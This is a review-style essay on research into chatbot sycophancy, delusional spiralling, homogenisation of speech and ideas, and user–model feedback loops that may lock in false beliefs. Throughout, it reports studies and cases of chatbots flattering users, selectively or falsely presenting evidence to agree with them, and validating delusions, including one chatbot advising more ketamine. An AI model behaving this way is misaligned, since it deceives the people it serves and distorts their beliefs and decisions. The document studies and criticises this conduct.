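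The results concern social norms as well as individual opinions. The expectation that people should apologise survives partly because friends and relatives disapprove of those who don't. When a chatbot tells half of the people blamed by a forum that they weren't at fault, it removes some of that disapproval, in private conversations that nobody else can challenge. It may tell both sides of the same quarrel that they are right, since each gives it a different account. If this happened often enough, fewer people would expect an apology or offer one. The experiments show weaker support for the norm after a single chat, but they don't show that the norm itself has changed.

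### How an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and report that the Human Line Project has collected almost 300 others. These cases can't show how common the problem is, or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway. Chandra and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether agreement alone could lead even a perfectly logical person into a false belief.

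Their simulated user wants to know which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

- The user voices one of the two views. The more she believes a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
- The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
- The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
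- The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If an undecided user happens to voice the false view and the chatbot supports it, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice it again, and a second supporting report raises her belief to 69%. Once the reports in favour of the false view outnumber those against it by 12, she is more than 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. The chatbot does not aim to convince her of anything, and the same process takes other users to near certainty in the true view.

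The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users ended up sure of the false view. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's view, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one.

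Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the spirals but didn't end them. An impartial chatbot reports evidence for the false view 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports that view, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A user who keeps voicing the false view will therefore hear more true evidence for it than against it.

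This first user updates her beliefs ideally but is wrong about her source. A second user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. She spiralled much less, and she could detect a very sycophantic chatbot. More surprisingly, when up to half of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled her more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

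The model leaves out most of what protects people in practice. Its simulated user has no source besides the chatbot, never tests a claim herself and keeps talking for 100 rounds. The model can show that even a rational user can fall into a spiral, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion and test it on people. They consider a chatbot that generates examples as though the user's guess were true. A user who takes these examples for independent evidence becomes more and more confident in that guess. But averaged over all the guesses users might start with, an example leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged, so the users as a group learn nothing.

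In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and a chatbot showed them another sequence. Only 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about the sequences found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The GPT-5.1 group's confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale, while the random-sequence group's fell by 57.

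A version of GPT-5.1 instructed to praise the participant did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. The harm in this task therefore seems to come more from the choice of examples than from flattery. The ordinary model may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit it. People also have little emotional stake in number puzzles, and they might defend a political or personal belief more stubbornly, or examine it more carefully.

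### Signs in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and two academic groups looked for such effects in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for three ways a conversation could leave people less in charge of their lives: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to hand over decisions that depend on their values.

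One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a chatbot confirming a delusion about a government plot would be a severe distortion of reality, and a user trusting only the chatbot's moral guidance would be a severe distortion of values. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

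About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort values or decisions was less common, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In relationship chats, Claude would label a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, or write messages that users apparently sent word for word.

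These figures describe potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some people, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. The true rates may be higher, because most people who regret something don't go back and tell the chatbot.

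Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at a low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The number of people affected may be smaller, since one person in a spiral may have dozens of these conversations. If the classifier wrongly marked just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of those 76,000 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

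The study also supports the view that sycophancy is a cause. Claude most often risked distorting reality by validating what users already believed, and rarely by inventing things outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably, and ratings fell below average only where users showed regret over an action or a value judgement.

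It is unclear how much newer models have improved. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Cheng and colleagues tested models available between March and August 2025. GPT-5.1, released after OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy, still gave people examples that fitted their guesses. None of these measurements covers a model released in 2026. Developers now also train models on written principles as well as on people's ratings, which could weaken the incentive to agree.

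### Don't friends flatter too?

People flattered one another long before chatbots existed. Chandra and colleagues mention King Lear, employees who tell their bosses what they want to hear, and teenage friends who confirm each other's gloomy thoughts until both feel worse. Their model would apply equally to a human flatterer. Cheng and colleagues gave people identical replies, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the approval affected their judgement about equally under either label. A single flattering reply from a chatbot is therefore no more harmful than one from a friend.

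Chatbots may flatter more often than friends do, but the studies don't establish how much more often. The human answers in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came from strangers and columnists, and a friend who hears one side of a quarrel is probably more lenient than they are. A chatbot is also available at any hour and will discuss the subject for as long as the user wants.

Most people have several friends, however, and one of them may object. If each of four friends independently takes someone's side 80% of the time, there is a 59% chance that at least one won't. Asking the same chatbot four times raises the chance of disagreement much less, because one model produces all four answers.

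Sycophantic chatbots may also make users' friends seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect over time, and its experiments included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' did not. Users who find their friends more tiring may consult them less, and so hear less from the people most likely to disagree with them.

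One difference is closer to a difference in kind. Batista and Griffiths point out that search engines select from existing material, whereas a chatbot writes new material on demand. Social media feeds also mostly select from existing material. A man who suspects his colleagues of stalking him will find no article about them, but a chatbot can go through the week's events with him and explain how each one fits his suspicion.

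The other difference is central control, the concern that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise about values. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change in training made it more flattering within two days, whereas a person's friends and colleagues don't all become more flattering in the same week. Central control also made the problem much easier to fix, since OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone in about 24 hours.

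## Are people who use chatbots becoming more alike in speech and ideas?

Chatbots' answers to open-ended requests resemble one another more than people's answers do, and people who write with AI produce somewhat more similar texts. There is much less evidence that people are becoming more alike in how they speak and think without a chatbot's help. Discussions of homogenisation (a fall in the variety of language, ideas or values across a group) often treat these claims as one, but they need separate evidence because someone can use a chatbot's answer without adopting its way of speaking or thinking.

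### The range of claims in chatbots' answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, measured how many different claims about the world people get when they ask language models about a topic. The researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic. A language model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and a program grouped those that meant the same thing.

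The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. If p is the share of all claims that belong to one group, the effective number is e^(−Σ p ln p), summed over all groups. A hundred equally common claims count as 100. If one claim makes up half the total and fifty others make up 1% each, those 51 claims count as only about 14 because one is repeated so often.

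By this measure, answers have become more varied since late 2022 in three of the four model families tested, but every model still offered a narrower range than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5 had the most varied answers, with an effective number of 2,621 compared with 3,110 for search, or about 16% less. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports the gap as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. The true gap was probably larger, because the sample of search results was less complete than the samples of answers. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since GPT-5 came out in 2025.

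Few people read 40 pages of search results. If most searchers click on the same one or two links, they don't see much variety either, so the comparison describes what each source offers rather than what people read.

Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on search results, with average variety rising from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of their training text. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. For topics from five of eight countries, the claims matched the English pages significantly better than the local-language pages, and for no country did the local-language pages match significantly better. People who ask in English about another country's history are therefore more likely to get the English-language account than the local one.

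### Similarity in creative answers

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks included listing unusual uses for a fork and naming ten unrelated words. Individual models scored about as well on originality as individual people, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. On average, two people's lists of uses differed by 0.74 and two models' lists by 0.46, on a scale where 0 means two answers have the same meaning. This comparison used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that near-copies of one model would not distort the result.

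Differences in phrasing explain part of the gap between people and models, which shrank to 0.85 for people versus 0.71 for models when the researchers compared only one-word answers. Instructing the models to be as novel and bold as possible raised their figure from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human one. Models from different developers differed from one another by 0.445, barely more than the 0.441 among five versions of Meta's Llama. All of these models are now at least two years old.

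In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. For example, when asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

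The similarity these scores measure is real, but a good part of it comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, though only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests.

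Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the widely repeated finding that models asked for a metaphor about time gave one of just two answers. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, supposedly the other main answer. Many other ideas appeared, each more rarely. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may just reflect what people would write. Schaeffer and colleagues could not check this because they suspected that a language model had written most of the metaphors they collected from people online. Wenger and Kenett's results are more informative because they compared the models with people, and also checked that comparison against answers that other researchers had collected before chatbots became common.

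### How post-training narrows answers

Rival models share much of their training data and methods, and post-training narrows their answers further. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) lists several studies in which models expressed a smaller range of concepts and used less varied language after post-training.

The arithmetic is the same as for sycophancy. Suppose a question has two reasonable answers, the model gives each of them half the time, and raters prefer the first in 55% of comparisons. The reward model then scores the first answer about 0.2 higher. If developers set β, the strength of the push towards high scores, to 5, the model gives the first answer 73% of the time. At a β of 20, it does so 98% of the time, so users rarely see the second answer even though raters preferred it in 45% of comparisons.

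A reward model can also score one answer above another when people have no preference between them. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the human ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of this drop is automatic, since any scorer will agree less well with ratings that differ only slightly. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will still push the chatbot towards it.

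Narrowing can also affect what a model can recognise. Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of cultural questions. When these models failed to argue the other side, they had usually lost the ability to tell which answer belonged to it. Training them on recognition alone restored much of what they had lost.

The rise in variety that Wright and colleagues measured is compatible with these results. Dierking and colleagues changed only the post-training, whereas each new commercial model also differs from the last in its data and design. Newer models may encode more knowledge and so produce more varied output, even if post-training still removes some of that variety.

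### Do texts written with AI become more alike?

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote short stories, some of them with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories of writers who could get up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than stories written without help. But these stories were also more alike, by 8.9% of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. These figures come from *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of this research.

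Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating with AI. Overall, the work became more similar, an effect Lee describes as small but statistically significant. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the two researchers suggest that what benefits individuals may harm the group. If so, writers have little reason to stop using AI, because someone who gives it up to keep fiction varied loses the whole personal benefit and adds almost nothing to the variety everyone enjoys.

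Similar suggestions can also make one culture's writing more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Whenever they paused, about half of them were shown GPT-4o's suggestions for continuing their sentences.

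The model's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food question and Christmas for the festival question. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. Indian participants who had suggestions finished 35% faster than those who wrote alone, which gave them a good reason to accept the help.

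The experiment is small, but random assignment makes it likely that the suggestions caused the change. It shows a change in texts rather than in people, because the model supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text made an Indian setting clear, but an opening such as "My favourite festival is" gave it no such clue.

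Other work suggests that AI changes style more than meaning. Nature Asia reports that Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. The rewritten texts varied 21% to 50% less in complexity, while 87% kept nearly the same meaning. Computer programs were also about six percentage points less accurate at guessing the writers' personal characteristics from the rewritten texts. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5, and a full rewrite changes a text more than occasional suggestions do.

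The cause is harder to identify outside experiments. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more articles each, and the articles became more alike in content and language. But this could have other causes. For example, many scientists started writing about AI in the same years, which would make their articles more similar even if they wrote every word themselves.

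*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) partly addresses this problem by accounting for differences between fields, journals and years. Articles that showed signs of AI help moved slightly closer to American scientific English after ChatGPT's release, with no such trend beforehand. But American scientists use chatbots too, so everyone may be moving towards the chatbots' English rather than towards American English.

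Papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, give a different result. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. It averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, and rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. The rise may reflect homogenisation, but chatbots could not have started it, because it began three conferences before any author could have used one. In 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest, the share fell back to 0.39%. Such counts are also easy to distort. In an initial count, the most widely shared phrases in the 2020 papers came from a copyright notice.

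### Speech and thought without the chatbot

The best evidence that chatbots change how people talk without their help is still the rise of words such as "delve" in podcasts. The case for a causal link is moderately strong, because the researchers allowed for earlier trends and backed up the podcast data with an experiment. But nobody knows which podcast speakers used chatbots. Some may have prepared with chatbot-written notes, and others may have picked up the words from articles or colleagues. A stronger study would follow the same speakers for years and compare those who started using chatbots with those who didn't.

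News articles show a similar change in vocabulary. Lee describes a 2026 study by Juzek of 34 languages, in which the 20 words AI uses most became more common in 26 of them, by 15.1% on average. But chatbots may have written some of those articles, so the study is weaker evidence about people's own language than the podcasts are.

Even if chatbots caused all these increases, speech would not necessarily have become more uniform. Suppose people choose between "explore" and "delve into", and use "explore" 95% of the time. The measure that Wright and colleagues apply to claims would give an effective vocabulary of 1.2 expressions. If "delve into" rises from 5% to 20%, the figure rises to 1.6. When a rare word becomes more common, it initially makes speech more varied, and it reduces variety only if it goes on to largely replace the alternatives. To show homogenisation, researchers would have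 to measure the variety of people's speech as a whole, not just count the words that chatbots use often.

The closest evidence on ideas comes from a laboratory experiment in *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's creative work with and without ChatGPT over seven days and followed up 30 days later. When participants no longer had ChatGPT, their creativity fell back to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike. This could be because they had absorbed the chatbot's habits. They may also have reused particular ideas they remembered from their sessions, which would be a much smaller change than a new way of thinking.

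In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, people's own views also changed. If millions of people used assistants with the same slant, their opinions should move closer together. But the researchers created that slant on purpose and studied one shift in opinion at a time. They did not measure whether the population's views had become less varied.

### What shared errors cost a crowd

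Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that variety in language, perspective and reasoning is essential to creativity and collective intelligence. The benefit of variety is easiest to calculate when a group pools its estimates.

Suppose 10,000 people estimate the length of a bridge, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 10/√10,000 = 0.1 metres. If any two people's errors correlate at 0.05, the typical error of the average is

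10 × √(0.05 + 0.95/10,000) ≈ 2.2 metres.

If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.05, a large crowd is about as accurate as 20 independent people. Adding a million more people would hardly help, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel. The problem would be hard to notice by comparing a few individuals, since each person is as accurate as before and such a small correlation barely shows between two people.

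A chatbot can make a crowd's average estimate less accurate even if it makes each person's estimate more accurate. If it halves everyone's typical error to 5 metres but introduces the same correlation of 0.05, the average is wrong by about 1.1 metres, 11 times as much as in the independent crowd.

However, people's errors were already correlated before chatbots, because people shared textbooks, newspapers and prejudices. If chatbots raise that correlation from 0.05 to 0.10, the typical error of the crowd's average grows from 2.2 to 3.2 metres. If they also halve individual errors, it falls to 1.6 metres, which is lower than before chatbots. The size of the harm therefore depends on how much error people already shared and how much more accurate chatbots make them. None of the studies described above measured either across a population.

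When a group needs only one good idea, averages matter less, and the harm from sameness is duplicated effort. If a hundred laboratories all ask a chatbot which drug to test, and all test the same one, they learn little more than one laboratory would.

### When convergence is agreement on the truth

Some convergence is desirable. Every chatbot should give 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell, for example. Wenger and Kenett used creativity tests because well-trained models ought to agree on factual questions.

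The effective number of claims counts false claims as much as true ones. If three web pages give wrong dates for the Berlin Wall, search scores higher for variety than a chatbot that leaves those dates out, even though the chatbot serves its users better. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity must be weighed alongside accuracy and relevance. The gap they found between GPT-5 and Google could therefore consist of valuable minority views, trivial details, errors or a mixture.

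Chatbot users might become more alike because they have better evidence or because they are repeating the chatbot. One way to tell is to check whether they also become more accurate, including on questions the chatbot often gets wrong. Better evidence should reduce their errors even on those questions, while repeating the chatbot would lead them to share its mistakes. Easy questions alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because people would look equally well informed either way.

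Accuracy can't justify convergence on questions that have no right answer. Pizza is not a more correct favourite food than biryani, and an Indian writer who moves towards American style has not learned anything about festivals. The preference for English-language accounts of other countries is harder to judge. Two accurate histories of a war may include different battles, victims and causes, so someone who reads only one may believe nothing false and still miss a great deal.

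### Can cultures replace the variety they lose?

Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, thinks culture is more resilient than these worries suggest. 刘 reports his point that globalisation has reduced variety by some broad measures, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale. People also want to be distinctive. According to the same article, more and more of them avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, especially if they worry that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's.

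Some evidence suggests that convergence on chatbot language can reverse. "Delve" fell below its earlier level in speech after it became notorious, and shared phrases at CHI became rarer in 2026, when they should have been most common. AI can also add variety. Go players invented new moves after AlphaGo's victory, and de Rooij, who had found a homogenising effect, also told *Nature* that models can lead people away from their usual ideas.

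But people can avoid only the influences they recognise. A word is easy to notice and replace, whereas few people would notice that they always consider the factors in a decision in the same order as a chatbot, or that they have stopped thinking of a particular objection. People turned against "delve" only after the press pointed it out, and no comparable list exists of chatbots' assumptions or arguments.

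New variety may also be a poor substitute for the old. When a language loses its last speakers, new slang elsewhere doesn't bring it back, even if the total number of ways to speak stays the same. Acerbi's argument is more reassuring about short-lived things such as catchphrases and writing styles, which people replace all the time, than about traditions that take generations to build.

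## Can a loop between users and models entrench false beliefs?

In theory, a chatbot and its users can reinforce one another's beliefs until the whole group is certain of something false, but nobody has yet shown this happening in a real population. Developers train new versions of chatbots on what people write and how they rate answers, so a belief that one version spreads can return in the training data of the next, where it looks like independent human opinion.

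Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of ideas or values permanently dominates and the alternatives become marginal or disappear. They support the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real chat logs.

### How evidence gets counted twice

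The mathematical model describes a group of N members, made up of one chatbot and N − 1 users. They all try to estimate the same unknown number, such as the average effect of a drug. At every step, each member makes a new measurement that contains some random error. Each member also has two beliefs:

- The private belief is the average of the member's own measurements. Its weight, p, is the number of measurements so far.
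- The aggregate belief combines the private belief with what the member hears from others. Its weight, q, shows how sure the member is, expressed as a number of measurements. Other members can see only this belief.

At each step, member i forms a new aggregate belief by two rules:

new qᵢ = pᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼqⱼ

new estimateᵢ = (pᵢ × private estimateᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼqⱼ × estimateⱼ) / new qᵢ

The sums cover all the other members, and use their aggregate beliefs from the step before. The number wᵢⱼ is how much member i trusts member j. At 0, i ignores j. At 1, i takes j's confidence at face value, and at 0.1, i treats 100 measurements' worth of confidence as 10. With three users, the full set of trust values, or trust matrix, looks like this:

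| Listener | Chatbot | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parameter λ₁ sets the chatbot's trust in each user and represents how strongly training on people's views affects it. λ₂ sets each user's trust in the chatbot. Users do not communicate with one another.

Adding the weights of two beliefs is correct if they rest on separate evidence, but the user's and the chatbot's beliefs don't. Suppose a user tells the chatbot that a drug works. The chatbot takes her view into account, and she treats its next answer as a second opinion. She has now counted her own evidence twice, and the chatbot then learns from her increased confidence. In a large group, her own view has little influence on the chatbot's answers, and most of what she counts again is other people's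 evidence that she had already heard from the chatbot.

Whether the echoes die out depends on how much evidence survives a trip around the loop. One measurement from one user adds λ₁ to the chatbot's confidence. Each of the N − 1 users then adds λ₂ times that amount to their own, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ comes back in total. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs converge on the truth if this product is 1 or less, and that they almost surely never do if it is greater than 1. (The theorem as printed refers to private estimates, which always converge on the truth, but the proof concerns the aggregate ones.)

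### A small change in trust

Suppose there are 100 users and both trust values are 0.095. Each trip around the loop multiplies the echo by 100 × 0.095 × 0.095 = 0.9025, so the echoes fade. After 200 steps, each user is as confident as if she had seen about 2,000 measurements. The group has made 20,200, so she is less confident than the pooled evidence justifies. In the long run, her typical error is less than a sixth of what it would be if she worked alone.

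If both trust values are 0.105, the product is 1.1025 and the echoes grow. A trip takes two steps, so after 200 steps the earliest echoes have grown about 17,000-fold (1.1025¹⁰⁰). Each user is then as confident as if she had seen four million measurements, about 200 times as many as the group has made. Her new measurements carry so little weight by comparison that her belief stops changing.

This belief is false in the theorem's sense because it is not exactly true, but it may be very close to the truth. With trust values of 0.105, the group's final error is typically about 2% of the error in a single measurement. A user working alone would need around 2,500 measurements to do as well. The group gets this close because, for some time before it stops learning, it combines measurements from 100 people whose errors are independent.

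Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, or when the truth changes later. In this example, a measurement made at step 100 gets less than 1% of the weight of one made at the first step. If an early, widely reported trial had wrongly found the drug safe, years of better data might not change the group's mind.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that nobody takes the loop into account. Qiu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that users tend to see chatbots as objective third parties, and that developers treat people's ratings as if earlier chatbots had not influenced them. But people may be warier than the model assumes. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations of sycophancy, a user who knew the chatbot might be biased fell into false beliefs much less often. Taking the loop into account would be harder than allowing for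 sycophancy, though, because a user would have to know how much of each answer was new evidence.

Users in the model also never talk to one another. Letting them do so would make lock-in easier by creating more routes for echoes. The theorem applies even without a chatbot. A hundred people who all talked to one another would lock in if each gave every other person's view more than about 1% of its face value (99 × 0.0101 ≈ 1). Most groups of friends or colleagues must exceed that level of trust, yet they sometimes change their minds. This suggests that people discount repeated opinions better than the model assumes.

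The threshold also becomes easier to cross as the number of users grows, if trust stays the same. With a million users, trust values of just over 0.001 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot simply averaged its users' views, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂ however many users there were. Lock-in would then happen only if users took the chatbot's claims at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either trust value for a real chatbot, so nobody knows whether today's systems cross the threshold.

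They do show that lock-in still happens when trust values differ between users and change slowly over time, as long as the combined product stays above 1. If people trusted a chatbot less after it gave bad advice, the product could fall below 1 and the echoes would fade. The loop may also be slow, since at 1.1025 per trip an echo takes about seven trips to double, and each trip through training may take months.

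Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a similar loop without runaway confidence. In their model, people listen to one another and to the AI, and each person's new belief is a weighted average. The group always reaches a consensus within the range of its original opinions, but the AI can make that consensus worse by giving some people's opinions too much weight.

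Acemoglu and colleagues study a society divided into a majority and a minority who talk mostly among themselves. If the AI retrains quickly, it learns opinions that the majority has already reinforced and sends them back to everyone. They prove that above a certain retraining speed, almost no weighting of the training data improves the consensus in every pattern of segregation and AI use they consider. With slower retraining, such a weighting is possible. If two-thirds of people belong to the majority and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes the consensus worse when the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight.

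Separate AI systems for separate topics always led to better learning than no AI, provided that the people with first-hand knowledge of a topic relied most on its system. Replacing these systems with one global AI made learning worse on at least one topic. In both models, therefore, a single system that learns from everyone and answers everyone is a source of risk, but only Qiu and colleagues' model predicts a sudden change at a certain level of trust.

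### A hundred artificial agents

The simulation uses opinions in ordinary language instead of numbers. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play both 100 people and the "authority" they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

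In each round, the authority read the agents' beliefs and stated one of its own. The agents then updated their beliefs according to the level of trust the researchers had given them. On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all held the same view. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. The researchers found the same pattern in eight runs.

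The instructions account for some of this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, and that agents "must take a unambiguous stance" instead of calling the issue complex. An agent that might have settled in the middle therefore had to pick a side. The agents also received no new evidence, whereas people in the mathematical model get some at every step. Because the topics were matters of opinion, the simulation can show that the agents converged, but not that they converged on a false belief.

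### What WildChat users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a third-party website. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and the researchers arranged these in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

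The main measure of diversity is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. It is 1 if the concepts are always unrelated and 0 if they are always identical. If the loop narrows people's ideas, this figure should fall over time, and fall faster after each new model version trained on newer human data.

The long-run trends were inconclusive. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. People may have begun to use the two models for different tasks, though the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference in moral and political topics.

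The results for the updates were more consistent. The trend in value-laden diversity bent downwards at all three updates with enough data. The test was a regression-kink design, which fits one curve to the data before an event and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes at that moment. Most other influences, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, should change gradually and so shouldn't produce a sudden bend.

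This method cannot always distinguish an effect of the update from other changes. A trend that was already curving can look like a sudden bend, and a holiday or news event may fall near the date of an update. With only three updates, one or two such coincidences would matter a lot. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and call the results early evidence.

Even if the updates did have an effect, that wouldn't prove that a loop exists. A new version that had learned nothing from recent users could still change what people ask about, for example by giving longer answers or refusing more political requests. The measure also tracks which subjects people mention rather than what they believe about them. If everyone argued about the same election, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed more than ever.

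A further test estimated whether each update reduced the diversity of each person's messages among the most active 1% of users, accounting for individual differences including language and how long they had used the site. All six versions of the test estimated a fall, but the main one, based on 181 users, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only two of the six were significant, and both used measures that the researchers considered secondary because they ignore how closely topics are related.

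### How a machine amplifies a small bias

The clearest evidence for the separate steps of a loop comes from laboratory experiments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of them with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

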